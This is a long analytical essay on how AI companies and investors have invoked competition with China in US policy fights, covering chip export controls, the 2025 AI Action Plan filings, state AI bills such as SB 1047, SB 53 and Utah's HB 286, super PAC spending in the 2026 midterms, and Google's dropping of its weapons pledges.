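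Tegmark wanted countries to develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, as fast as possible, and to hold back AGI until its makers could give quantitative guarantees of safety, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. A reader fairly complained that this definition made the proposal little more than advice to build AI safely. His plan also depended on leaders in both countries sharing his view of the danger. He said that China's leaders seemed more worried than Western ones, though another reader found the evidence rather weak.

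Amodei does not seem to have answered Tegmark by name. The nearest thing to a reply came when Schneider asked how someone who had warned about races could support export controls. Amodei said he was still worried about a race. If the United States and China were neck and neck, neither would dare to slow down. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself with safety laws. But a country can stay ahead either by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and only speeding up leaves less time for caution. With a two-year lead, American developers might spend six months making their systems safe. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

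Chip controls address part of Tegmark's objection, which was mainly to scaling quickly, because a country can restrict its rival's chips without scaling any faster itself. Amodei's position is also quite different from the usual complaint that safety rules will let China win, since he wanted the chip controls to make room for such rules.

The argument is weak because nothing requires companies to use their lead over China to improve safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also race each other, and having a Chinese rival two years behind does not slow them. Amodei recognized this and told Schneider that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law". But he and Pottinger had not asked Trump for such a law. They had made the much smaller request that the government assess the threats from AI systems.

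Amodei was sceptical of a deal with China but not opposed to one. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that a narrow deal on AI systems acting against human interests might be possible, and that strong evidence of danger could make a broader one possible. He and Tegmark therefore agreed that evidence might persuade both governments to stop, but disagreed about what to do before it arrived.

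### What Amodei said about abuse at home

These texts are mostly about China, but Amodei also acknowledged problems in democracies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he mentioned "frequent (and recent) backsliding" from democracy and wrote that "even within democracies, injustices happen all the time". He suggested using AI to make courts less biased and to monitor police and judges for rights violations, which might make constitutions "more self-enforcing". In the introduction he also warned against grandiose talk by AI leaders and against the idea that companies should shape the world on their own.

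There he did not describe a democratic government or an AI company using powerful AI to take control. He treated domestic injustice mainly as an old problem that AI might help solve.

In the op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger said that "free societies with democratic oversight and the rule of law" must set the norms for AI. They also wanted the government to assess how AI systems "might be used against Americans". That phrase could cover abuse by American officials, but it directly follows a mention of national-security threats, so they probably meant foreign enemies and terrorists. They did not mention abuse by AI companies.

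In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei discussed only the Chinese government's abuses, writing that it had "committed human rights violations" and would be "far more unfettered" if it matched the United States in AI. He was more open with live audiences. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he supported using AI for national security with "the right guardrails", though his only example of a limit was that AI should not fire nuclear weapons without a human involved. Until 2026, he did not rank AI companies among the actors who might seize power.

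### If the leading democracy becomes less democratic

The entente strategy would work just as well for a country that had stopped being a democracy. Chips, data centres and military superiority give power to whoever governs the country that has them. A president who ignored the courts and intimidated the press would control all three, and could offer AI's benefits to governments that flattered him.

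Amodei's hope for a durable advantage makes this problem worse. Other countries will eventually catch up with a bad American government if its lead is temporary, but not if it is permanent. An "eternal 1991" requires the leading democracies to stay democratic for as long as they lead, and Amodei's own remark about backsliding is a reason not to count on that.

Amodei hoped that AI would strengthen democracy within countries, partly because democratic governments could use it to counter foreign propaganda and get uncensored information to people living under dictators. But he was assuming that democracies would control the most powerful AI, so his hope doesn't address the worry that the leading country will stop being a democracy. A government that could win an information war abroad with AI could also use it against its own voters.

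The other members of the coalition might offer some protection if the United States government turned authoritarian. The country depends on Taiwan for its best chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, and both allies could refuse to supply it. But a refusal would only cut off future chips, and as Amodei told Schneider about China, a country that already has enough chips "can make model after model".

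A defender of the strategy could say that none of this is a reason to help China. If an American president abused AI, Chinese data centres full of Nvidia chips would not protect Americans, and people elsewhere would face two dangerous governments. The defender could add that Americans would still have courts and elections. This argument is a good defence of chip controls, but a poor defence of seeking lasting military superiority or of giving the American government powerful AI without firm limits on its domestic use.

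Amodei's stated principle supports such limits. He told Schneider that his concern was "authoritarian systems of government, wherever they exist", and that he would have viewed China completely differently if it had liberalised. By the same reasoning, his view of the United States should change if it became authoritarian. He did not say how authoritarian it would have to become, who would judge, or what Anthropic would do about models the government was already using.

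Members of a coalition could agree in advance that each of them, including the United States, must let courts and legislators inspect how its government uses AI, and that any member that refuses will lose access to the others' chips and machines. Amodei and Pottinger asked for verifiable promises only from countries that wanted American chips, and those promises were about China.

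## OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the US AI Action Plan

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers and works for the military. A code on the page led to a letter about China's progress in AI, with a five-point plan for winning. Transformer notes that Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022.

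Two days later Trump ordered his staff to write a national AI plan that would "sustain and enhance" American dominance. The White House asked for comments in February and later published more than 10,000 of them (White House, 2025). Just Security lists think tanks, a civil liberties group and a news publishers' association among the respondents, alongside the AI companies. Anyone who wanted to influence the plan had a reason to write about dominance, so the language of the comments is weak evidence of what the respondents believed, and their requests are more informative.

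OpenAI (2025) sent its reply on 13 March under Chris Lehane's name. Transformer correctly counted more than 30 mentions of China in the 15 pages. "PRC" (People's Republic of China) appears 19 times, "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) 12 times, "China" three times and "Chinese" twice, for a total of 36, or 33 if phrases such as "CCP-controlled China" are counted once. Transformer also said that China came up in every policy proposal, which is true only if "proposal" means each of the five broad headings. Under government adoption, for example, Lehane mentioned China once in the summary but not in the detailed requests.

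The table lists the five groups of proposals. The last two columns are mostly inferred from them, because OpenAI wrote little about what it would gain or what others would lose.

| Proposal | Reason involving China | Gain to OpenAI | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: companies in a voluntary federal partnership would escape state rules on frontier model security | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | Fewer duties, less liability and an easier path to federal contracts | State legislatures, and people who would lose the protection of state law |
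| Exports: promote American AI in friendly countries, keep strict controls on China and seek global bans on Huawei chips | China will draw other countries into using its AI | More customers and weaker competitors | Chinese companies, and foreign buyers who would lose a supplier |
| Copyright: preserve developers' ability to train on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use such works whatever the law says | Free training data and less risk from lawsuits | Writers, artists and publishers who might otherwise collect licence fees |
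| Infrastructure: tax credits, loans, guarantees and faster permits | China can commandeer resources, and may attract investment that the United States fails to use | Cheaper capital and faster access to electricity | Taxpayers, some electricity customers and people who live near the projects |
| Government adoption: quicker security approval and federal money for custom models | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military | A very large customer | Taxpayers, and people whose data agencies would use in tests before full approval |

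### State laws and the powers of government

OpenAI first proposed a form of federal preemption, in which a national rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. It cited 781 AI-related bills in the states that year. It wanted the federal government to shield companies from state rules on frontier models if they worked with it "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". A company that left the partnership might lose this protection, but OpenAI did not describe any safety duty that a company would have to meet to stay in.

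The point about China is partly right, because California can sue OpenAI much more easily than it can sue a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download. But the size of the disadvantage depends on what the laws would cost, and OpenAI gave no estimate. The 781 were bills, not laws, and the governor had already vetoed OpenAI's one named example, California's SB 1047. OpenAI acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress, which the industry later fought hard to get.

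The filing addresses abuse of power by governments better than Altman's 2024 op-ed did. One of OpenAI's principles for democratic AI was "preventing government use of AI tools to amass power and control their citizens", which would cover an American president as well as a Chinese one. But OpenAI did not turn this principle into a limit on American agencies. It used its democratic principles mainly to decide which foreign countries should get American technology, while asking the US government to adopt AI faster and to pay for models trained on classified data.

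OpenAI also wrote that people's freedom to benefit from AGI needed protection from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". A democracy would use some of those laws to control OpenAI. The filing contains almost nothing about the company's own power beyond support for free and fair competition.

### The copyright argument

Fair use is an American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. Courts look at the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work, among other things. OpenAI argued as follows:

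1. Training a model is fair use, because the model learns patterns from works and does not reproduce them or reduce their commercial value.
2. Chinese developers will have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data.
3. More data makes better models.
4. If American companies lose fair use while Chinese developers keep their access, "the race for AI is effectively over" and America loses.
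5. The US government should therefore defend fair use as a matter of national security.

Whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use does not depend on competition with China. If OpenAI is right about the law, the training is legal regardless of that competition. If it is wrong, copying by Chinese companies would not make American copying lawful, though Congress might see it as a reason to change the law.

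Some who don't sell AI models also sided with OpenAI on fair use. Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, wrote in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that precedent and sound policy both favoured fair use, and that the government must be ready to act if courts disagreed. The Library Copyright Alliance's *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise asked courts to treat the copying that many AI activities need as fair use.

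OpenAI's claim that Chinese developers will have access to copyrighted work is plausible but unproven. OpenAI inferred it from China's state support for important industries and wrote that there was "little doubt" about it. If the claim is true, American copyright restrictions would not keep novels out of Chinese training data. OpenAI concluded that the restrictions would therefore do little for novelists, but novelists might still collect fees from American developers.

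The argument's biggest error is to treat losing fair use as losing the data. Without fair use, American companies could still buy licences, and Congress could set a standard fee. OpenAI also suggested opening more government data in case copyright rules became stricter. Permission might still be very expensive and slow to get, since a large training set includes works by huge numbers of people, some of whom nobody can find.

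High licence fees would also hurt small developers more than OpenAI, so a strict copyright rule might concentrate the industry further. OpenAI made a version of this point about Europe, where copyright owners can withdraw their works from training. This is a better argument for fair use than OpenAI's argument about China.

It is also unclear whether a shortage of data would decide the race. In the same filing, OpenAI wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, including computing power. By that formula, more computing power could make up for some of the missing data. Amodei had argued six weeks earlier that chips were China's main constraint. If so, the United States would keep a large advantage even if its developers had to pay for books.

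The same reasoning would also justify abolishing American privacy law, since Chinese developers who ignored privacy would get more data too, but few people would accept that argument. Gilad Abiri criticises this kind of competitive deregulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI also complained that the Communist Party regards violations of American intellectual property rights as "a feature, not a flaw". That complaint is consistent with OpenAI's training on copyrighted works only if such training is fair use, and China's behaviour doesn't determine whether it is.

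OpenAI's requests were milder than its talk of losing the race. It wanted the government to resist stricter copyright rules abroad, check how much data American companies could get, open more government data and weigh in on lawsuits where necessary. OpenAI was asking the government to preserve what the company took to be existing law, although Transformer describes this as an attempt to roll back copyright restrictions.

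### What Anthropic and Google asked for

Google asked for much the same as OpenAI on state laws and copyright without relying on China. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) supported federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, mainly because fragmented regulation slows development. It also defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. Its main reason for fair use was that negotiations with data owners are unpredictable and lengthy. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" but mentioned China only twice, both times in a passage on patents, and most of its case does not depend on a rival country. This suggests OpenAI would have wanted these policies anyway and used China to make them more persuasive, although it may also have believed what it wrote.

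Anthropic (2025) had filed a week earlier and took no position on copyright or state AI laws. It mentioned China six times, three of them in its chip proposals, which were stricter than OpenAI's. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip exports to the middle tier. Buyers there could order up to 1,700 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold to make smuggling harder. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

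OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move many more countries into the top one, with no cap on computing power. Google objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, of which it is one. All three companies supported American leadership but disagreed about which exports would help it. Google's position, at least, closely matched its business interests.

They also differed on whether the law should bind them. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with aspects of biological weapons development. It wrote that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. This was a real concession, but Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough, and it wanted the government to get better at gathering evidence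 before deciding.

OpenAI's clearest proposal to place a duty on itself was "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities", though it did not say how much. The requirement would spread access to AI, but would not let anyone outside OpenAI inspect its models.

Google wanted government evaluations of major risks to be voluntary and opposed making developers responsible when customers misuse their models. It also opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or help adversaries get around a model's protections. However, Google made the most concrete request of the three on abuse by the American government when it recommended keeping existing guidelines for restricting and monitoring how national security agencies use AI.

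### What the White House adopted

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan matches the companies' requests most closely on infrastructure. OpenAI had suggested categorical exclusions, which exempt certain kinds of project from a full environmental review, and the White House recommended them for data centres. The White House also wanted to open federal land for data centres and power plants, much as Anthropic had suggested, but it did not adopt Anthropic's target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027. The administration quickly issued orders on data-centre permits and AI exports, which the government's *AI Action Plan* website dates to 23 July.

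The White House wanted agencies, as far as practicable, to give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit. Anthropic had proposed something similar.

In the export section, the White House planned to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications, which fits OpenAI's wish to spread American AI. It also wanted to check where advanced chips are and restrict more of the components in chipmaking machines, which is closer to Anthropic's approach.

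The companies that wanted relief from state laws got only part of it. The White House put financial pressure on states but did not override their laws. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money and to limit funds if those rules might make the funding less effective. It also wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

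The White House did not adopt the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic had been willing to accept. OpenAI had suggested requiring companies to give universities computing power, while the White House proposed partnerships with leading technology companies to improve researchers' access to it. The White House wanted federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers, and left out Anthropic's idea that testing could become mandatory if the evidence justified it.

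The Action Plan added a condition that none of the three had requested, which was that agencies should buy language models only from developers who make them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Whoever runs the government would have to decide what counts as bias, and could use that power to pressure companies over their models' answers.

Other parts of the plan might spread power more widely. The White House supported open models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because start-ups that use them don't depend on a single provider. It also wanted a better market for computing power, so that academics and small companies wouldn't need long contracts with the largest cloud providers.

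Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its filing. The overlap does not prove influence, because the administration had wanted more energy and fewer regulations before any of the companies filed. Anthropic praised Trump's existing efforts on energy, and OpenAI endorsed data centre financing methods it described as "already proposed by this Administration". Several companies made similar requests, so any influence would be hard to trace to one of them. Officials could also have brought industry ideas with them. Michael Kratsios, one of the three who signed the plan's introduction, had been a managing director at Scale AI, according to Transformer.

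OpenAI had warned that America would lose the AI race to China without fair use, but the White House's published plan did not mention copyright. Invoking China was therefore not enough to get a company everything it wanted. Drafts or meeting records could show whether a filing changed anybody's mind.

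## Campaigns against state AI laws, and what lawmakers and voters did

In several fights over state AI bills, companies and investors argued that the laws would help China. These fights are a better place to look for the argument's effects than a national plan, because a bill passes or fails and somebody usually has to explain why.

Marc Andreessen set out the reasoning in a 2023 essay. The highlights in buchman.co.il's *Why AI will save the world* include his argument that Chinese dominance is AI's greatest risk. Andreessen thought the Chinese Communist Party, which is also developing AI, meant to spread its system wherever it ran 5G networks, lent money for infrastructure or offered consumer apps such as TikTok, which he saw as front ends for centrally commanded AI. He therefore worried more about Beijing controlling the software the world runs on than about a Chinese army with better weapons.

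According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen wanted large companies and start-ups to build AI aggressively without government interference. He also wanted no barriers to open-source AI. He worried about the power of American companies, which Altman left out of his op-ed a year later. He feared that big companies would exaggerate the risks of AI to win rules that shielded them from competitors. On this view, a safety law itself concentrates power, and the solution is fewer rules. Fewer rules would suit his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology companies.

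A safety law helps China only if it slows American developers enough that they lose their lead, and some laws would slow them much more than others. Andreessen's enthusiasm for open-source AI is also awkward for his argument, because Chinese developers can download an open American model as easily as anyone else. He could answer that free American models would attract countries that might otherwise use Chinese ones, which at least fits the danger he described.

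### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz used the China argument against SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models above a certain level of computing power. Gluck (2024) explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that it aimed to prevent their use for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and creating weapons of mass destruction.

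The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) lists some of the duties the vetoed bill would have placed on developers. They would have had to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

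Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website where opponents urged Californians to contact their assembly members, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature still passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and suggested that it might be better to consider a system's actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill might therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

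These objections have little to do with China. Taken at face value, they support a law that covers more models, which is the opposite of what Andreessen wanted. The governor's published reasons may not be his real ones, and someone may have made the China argument to him in private. But OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill on several grounds, so the veto is better evidence of the industry's influence than of the China argument's effect.

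A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. DeepSeek's success had by then made Chinese competition look much more serious, so if fear of China had been the main obstacle, SB 53 should have been harder to enact than the 2024 bill. It probably succeeded because it required less of the companies.

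### What senators heard, and how they voted

The argument had been familiar in Washington for years. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach counts 21 witnesses in one passage and 16 in another, where ten of the 16 came from industry. Leach sorted passages of about three lines each into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and a belief Leach calls "AI nationalism".

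AI nationalism, as Leach uses the term, is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Examples include two independent arguments made to senators. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company called DeepMedia AI, warned them against copying China's state-driven way of regulating technology, arguing that strict rules would make America more like China. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, wanted them to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", out of concern that strict rules might let China catch up.

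Leach writes that senators took up these ideas after industry representatives had laid them out, but the examples don't establish that order. The clearest statement about China by a senator came from Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, who was concerned that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values. He spoke at the first hearing, before Dally at the third (according to Leach's list of witnesses) and Gupta at the fifth. Coons could have got the idea from many places, including the commission on AI that Eric Schmidt had chaired. In the passage Leach quotes, Coons asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy and did not use his concern about China as a reason to leave companies alone.

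Leach doesn't report how often each argument came up or compare senators' positions before and after they heard it. The study is good evidence that witnesses and senators made these arguments, but it can't show that the arguments changed what any senator was willing to pass.

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws. That year, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads about the race with China and the need to "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead.

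On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin probably overstates the opposition, since senators who expect to lose a vote often join the winning side. Some may also have wanted a national rule but opposed a ten-year ban on state laws with nothing to replace them. Even so, the result suggests that citing competition with China does not guarantee that a measure will pass Congress.

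The industry was also divided over the moratorium. Dario Amodei had attacked it in the *New York Times* that June. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, quotes his argument that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year ban on state regulation.

Kelly's word "patchwork" suggests an argument for federal preemption that doesn't depend on competition with China. A company that sells the same product in fifty states would rather follow one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the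 association's own assumptions.

By 2026 Kelly had also begun to use China as an argument against people who wanted regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it". A proposal doesn't become bad because a rival government likes it, and a senator who has to deny helping China has less time to explain what the proposal would do. A foreign propaganda campaign, if there was one, would still be worth exposing.

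### Pressure from the White House and the states' response

After the Senate vote, President Trump tried to get around Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with laws deemed "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

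Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main legal objection. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. None of these measures was a statute, so states could still pass AI laws if they were willing to risk being sued and losing some money.

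Two states backed away from AI bills in 2026. In Utah, the Republican representative Doug Fiefia wrote HB 286, a bill covering developers of very large models. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and given employees who exposed problems a right to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee passed the bill with no votes against. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the Senate. Fiefia then won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so Republican primary voters do not seem to have objected to the bill.

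Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The new law relies mostly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Other states went ahead with AI laws. Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5, a broad AI law. CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, arguing that it would create a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. California kept SB 53, and New York adopted the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models by state legislator Alex Bores that takes effect in January 2027.

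The record is therefore mixed. Utah legislators backed down after a letter from the White House, and Colorado legislators did so after lawsuits. They may have worried about China, but they also had these more immediate reasons. The race narrative could still have mattered indirectly if White House officials applied the pressure because of it. The administration had titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", though it also disliked regulation for ordinary economic reasons.

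### Two political funds that both want America to lead

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. Transformer quotes the fund as aiming to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The fund wanted light national rules in place of state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that it planned to spend $125 million in 2026.

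*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains the campaign spending model, which came from a cryptocurrency fund called Fairshake. Donors build up a huge reserve, spend some of it to defeat candidates who oppose them, and give money to allies in both parties. Even without any argument about China, such a fund can influence a legislator who has never received money from it, because she knows it might spend against her at the next election.

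A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support candidates who wanted stricter rules. On 12 February 2026, the day of the White House letter to Utah, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit part. The group would oppose federal preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote that effective rules meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

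In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The company now thought transparency was not enough. It wanted governments to be able to fine developers and, as a last resort, block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Amodei had separately given $1 million to the network's super PAC, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

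The gifts show that frontier developers disagreed about regulation but agreed that America should stay ahead of China. Leading the Future treated safety laws as a handicap that America could not accept in a race with China. Anthropic wanted to regulate American companies and also slow China down by limiting its chips. In February it wanted policies that would "keep America ahead in the AI race", and in July it wanted tighter chip controls so that democracies' technology would not advance "authoritarian AI". Some of Anthropic's competitors replied that the rules it supported would weaken America against China. Both sides used the same rival to support opposite policies, so a mention of China is not always an argument against regulation.

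Anthropic's spending is open to the same suspicion as its rivals'. When it warned in 2025 about a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of trying to scare legislators into banning open-source models. Rules that only large companies could afford to follow would help Anthropic against smaller competitors. Anthropic responds that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That would protect small companies, but a well-funded rival with an open model might still find the rules harder to meet than Anthropic would.

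The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York and lost the Democratic primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", but by these figures the pro-regulation network supporting him spent almost twice as much as the network opposing him.

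Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days at the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and its organisers credited a backlash against spending by the other side.

### What the midterms and the polls can tell us

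Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms. When NDTV Profit counted, 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress had won and two races were undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races. Cryptocurrency and AI funds backed the losing side in nine of the 12 races decided by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. But much of this was cryptocurrency money, including $64 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and Sledge found in late October that the AI funds had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. White's figures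 are therefore a poor measure of how voters respond to AI money.

The funds could not rely on the winning candidates they had backed, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Meanwhile, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had worked on Colorado's original AI law. Both worked on state AI laws and will now vote on whether Congress should override such laws.

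In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. But people with strong views on AI also had strong views on other issues. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Democrats might well have won without any AI funds in the election.

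These results don't show whether voters find the China argument persuasive. The spending totals do not separate advertisements about China from those about other subjects, and a fund that wants to defeat a supporter of AI regulation can attack him over taxes or immigration. General polls don't help much either. Anthropic cited one in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Years of talk about a race with China had not made most of them content with the existing rules, but the figure might have been higher or lower without it.

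None of this evidence isolates the effect of mentioning China. A researcher could test that effect by describing a bill like SB 53 to two random groups of voters and telling only one group that opponents think it would help China overtake the United States. The difference in support would measure the claim's immediate effect. A third group could hear that opponents think the bill would eliminate jobs, which would show whether the China claim lowers support more than a different objection does. A fourth could hear the China claim together with a reply, since voters in a real campaign usually hear both. The experiment would still not cover legislators, who also think about donors, lawsuits and federal money.

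### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law that overrides state AI laws. The main attempt in 2026 came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their draft from early June. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze because they expected companies to use the freeze in court to get state protections struck down.

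In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covered only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Fiefia's bill in Utah. The act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would have kept their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their protections for children. The act was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but it would still have blocked new state laws of the kind Fiefia wanted.

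The election weakened that proposal further. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced the ban with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws remain in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that participants at a panel in Washington on 1 December still disagreed about who should make the rules. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, and he objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler thought Congress should match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, head of CCIA, wanted one national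 standard and complained that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. In Keith's account, he based his argument on the cost of complying with different laws, especially for small businesses, not on competition with China.

A federal floor would not satisfy Schruers, because companies would still face different laws in states that chose to go further. Leading the Future's spokesman has noted that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats. The 60-vote rule makes it easier for the industry to block a federal safety law, but preemption normally needs 60 votes too. If neither side gets them, the state laws stay in force.

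## Google and Anthropic on military and surveillance use by their own government

People who want democracies to lead in AI still have to decide what a democratic government may do with it. Google faced this question in February 2025, when it dropped its promises not to build certain weapons and surveillance tools. Anthropic faced it a year later, when it insisted on two limits on military use and the US government blacklisted the company.

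### Google gives up its 2018 pledges

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract, and published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

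Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, explained the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI* (2025). They described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights. They wanted companies and governments with these values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not name China.

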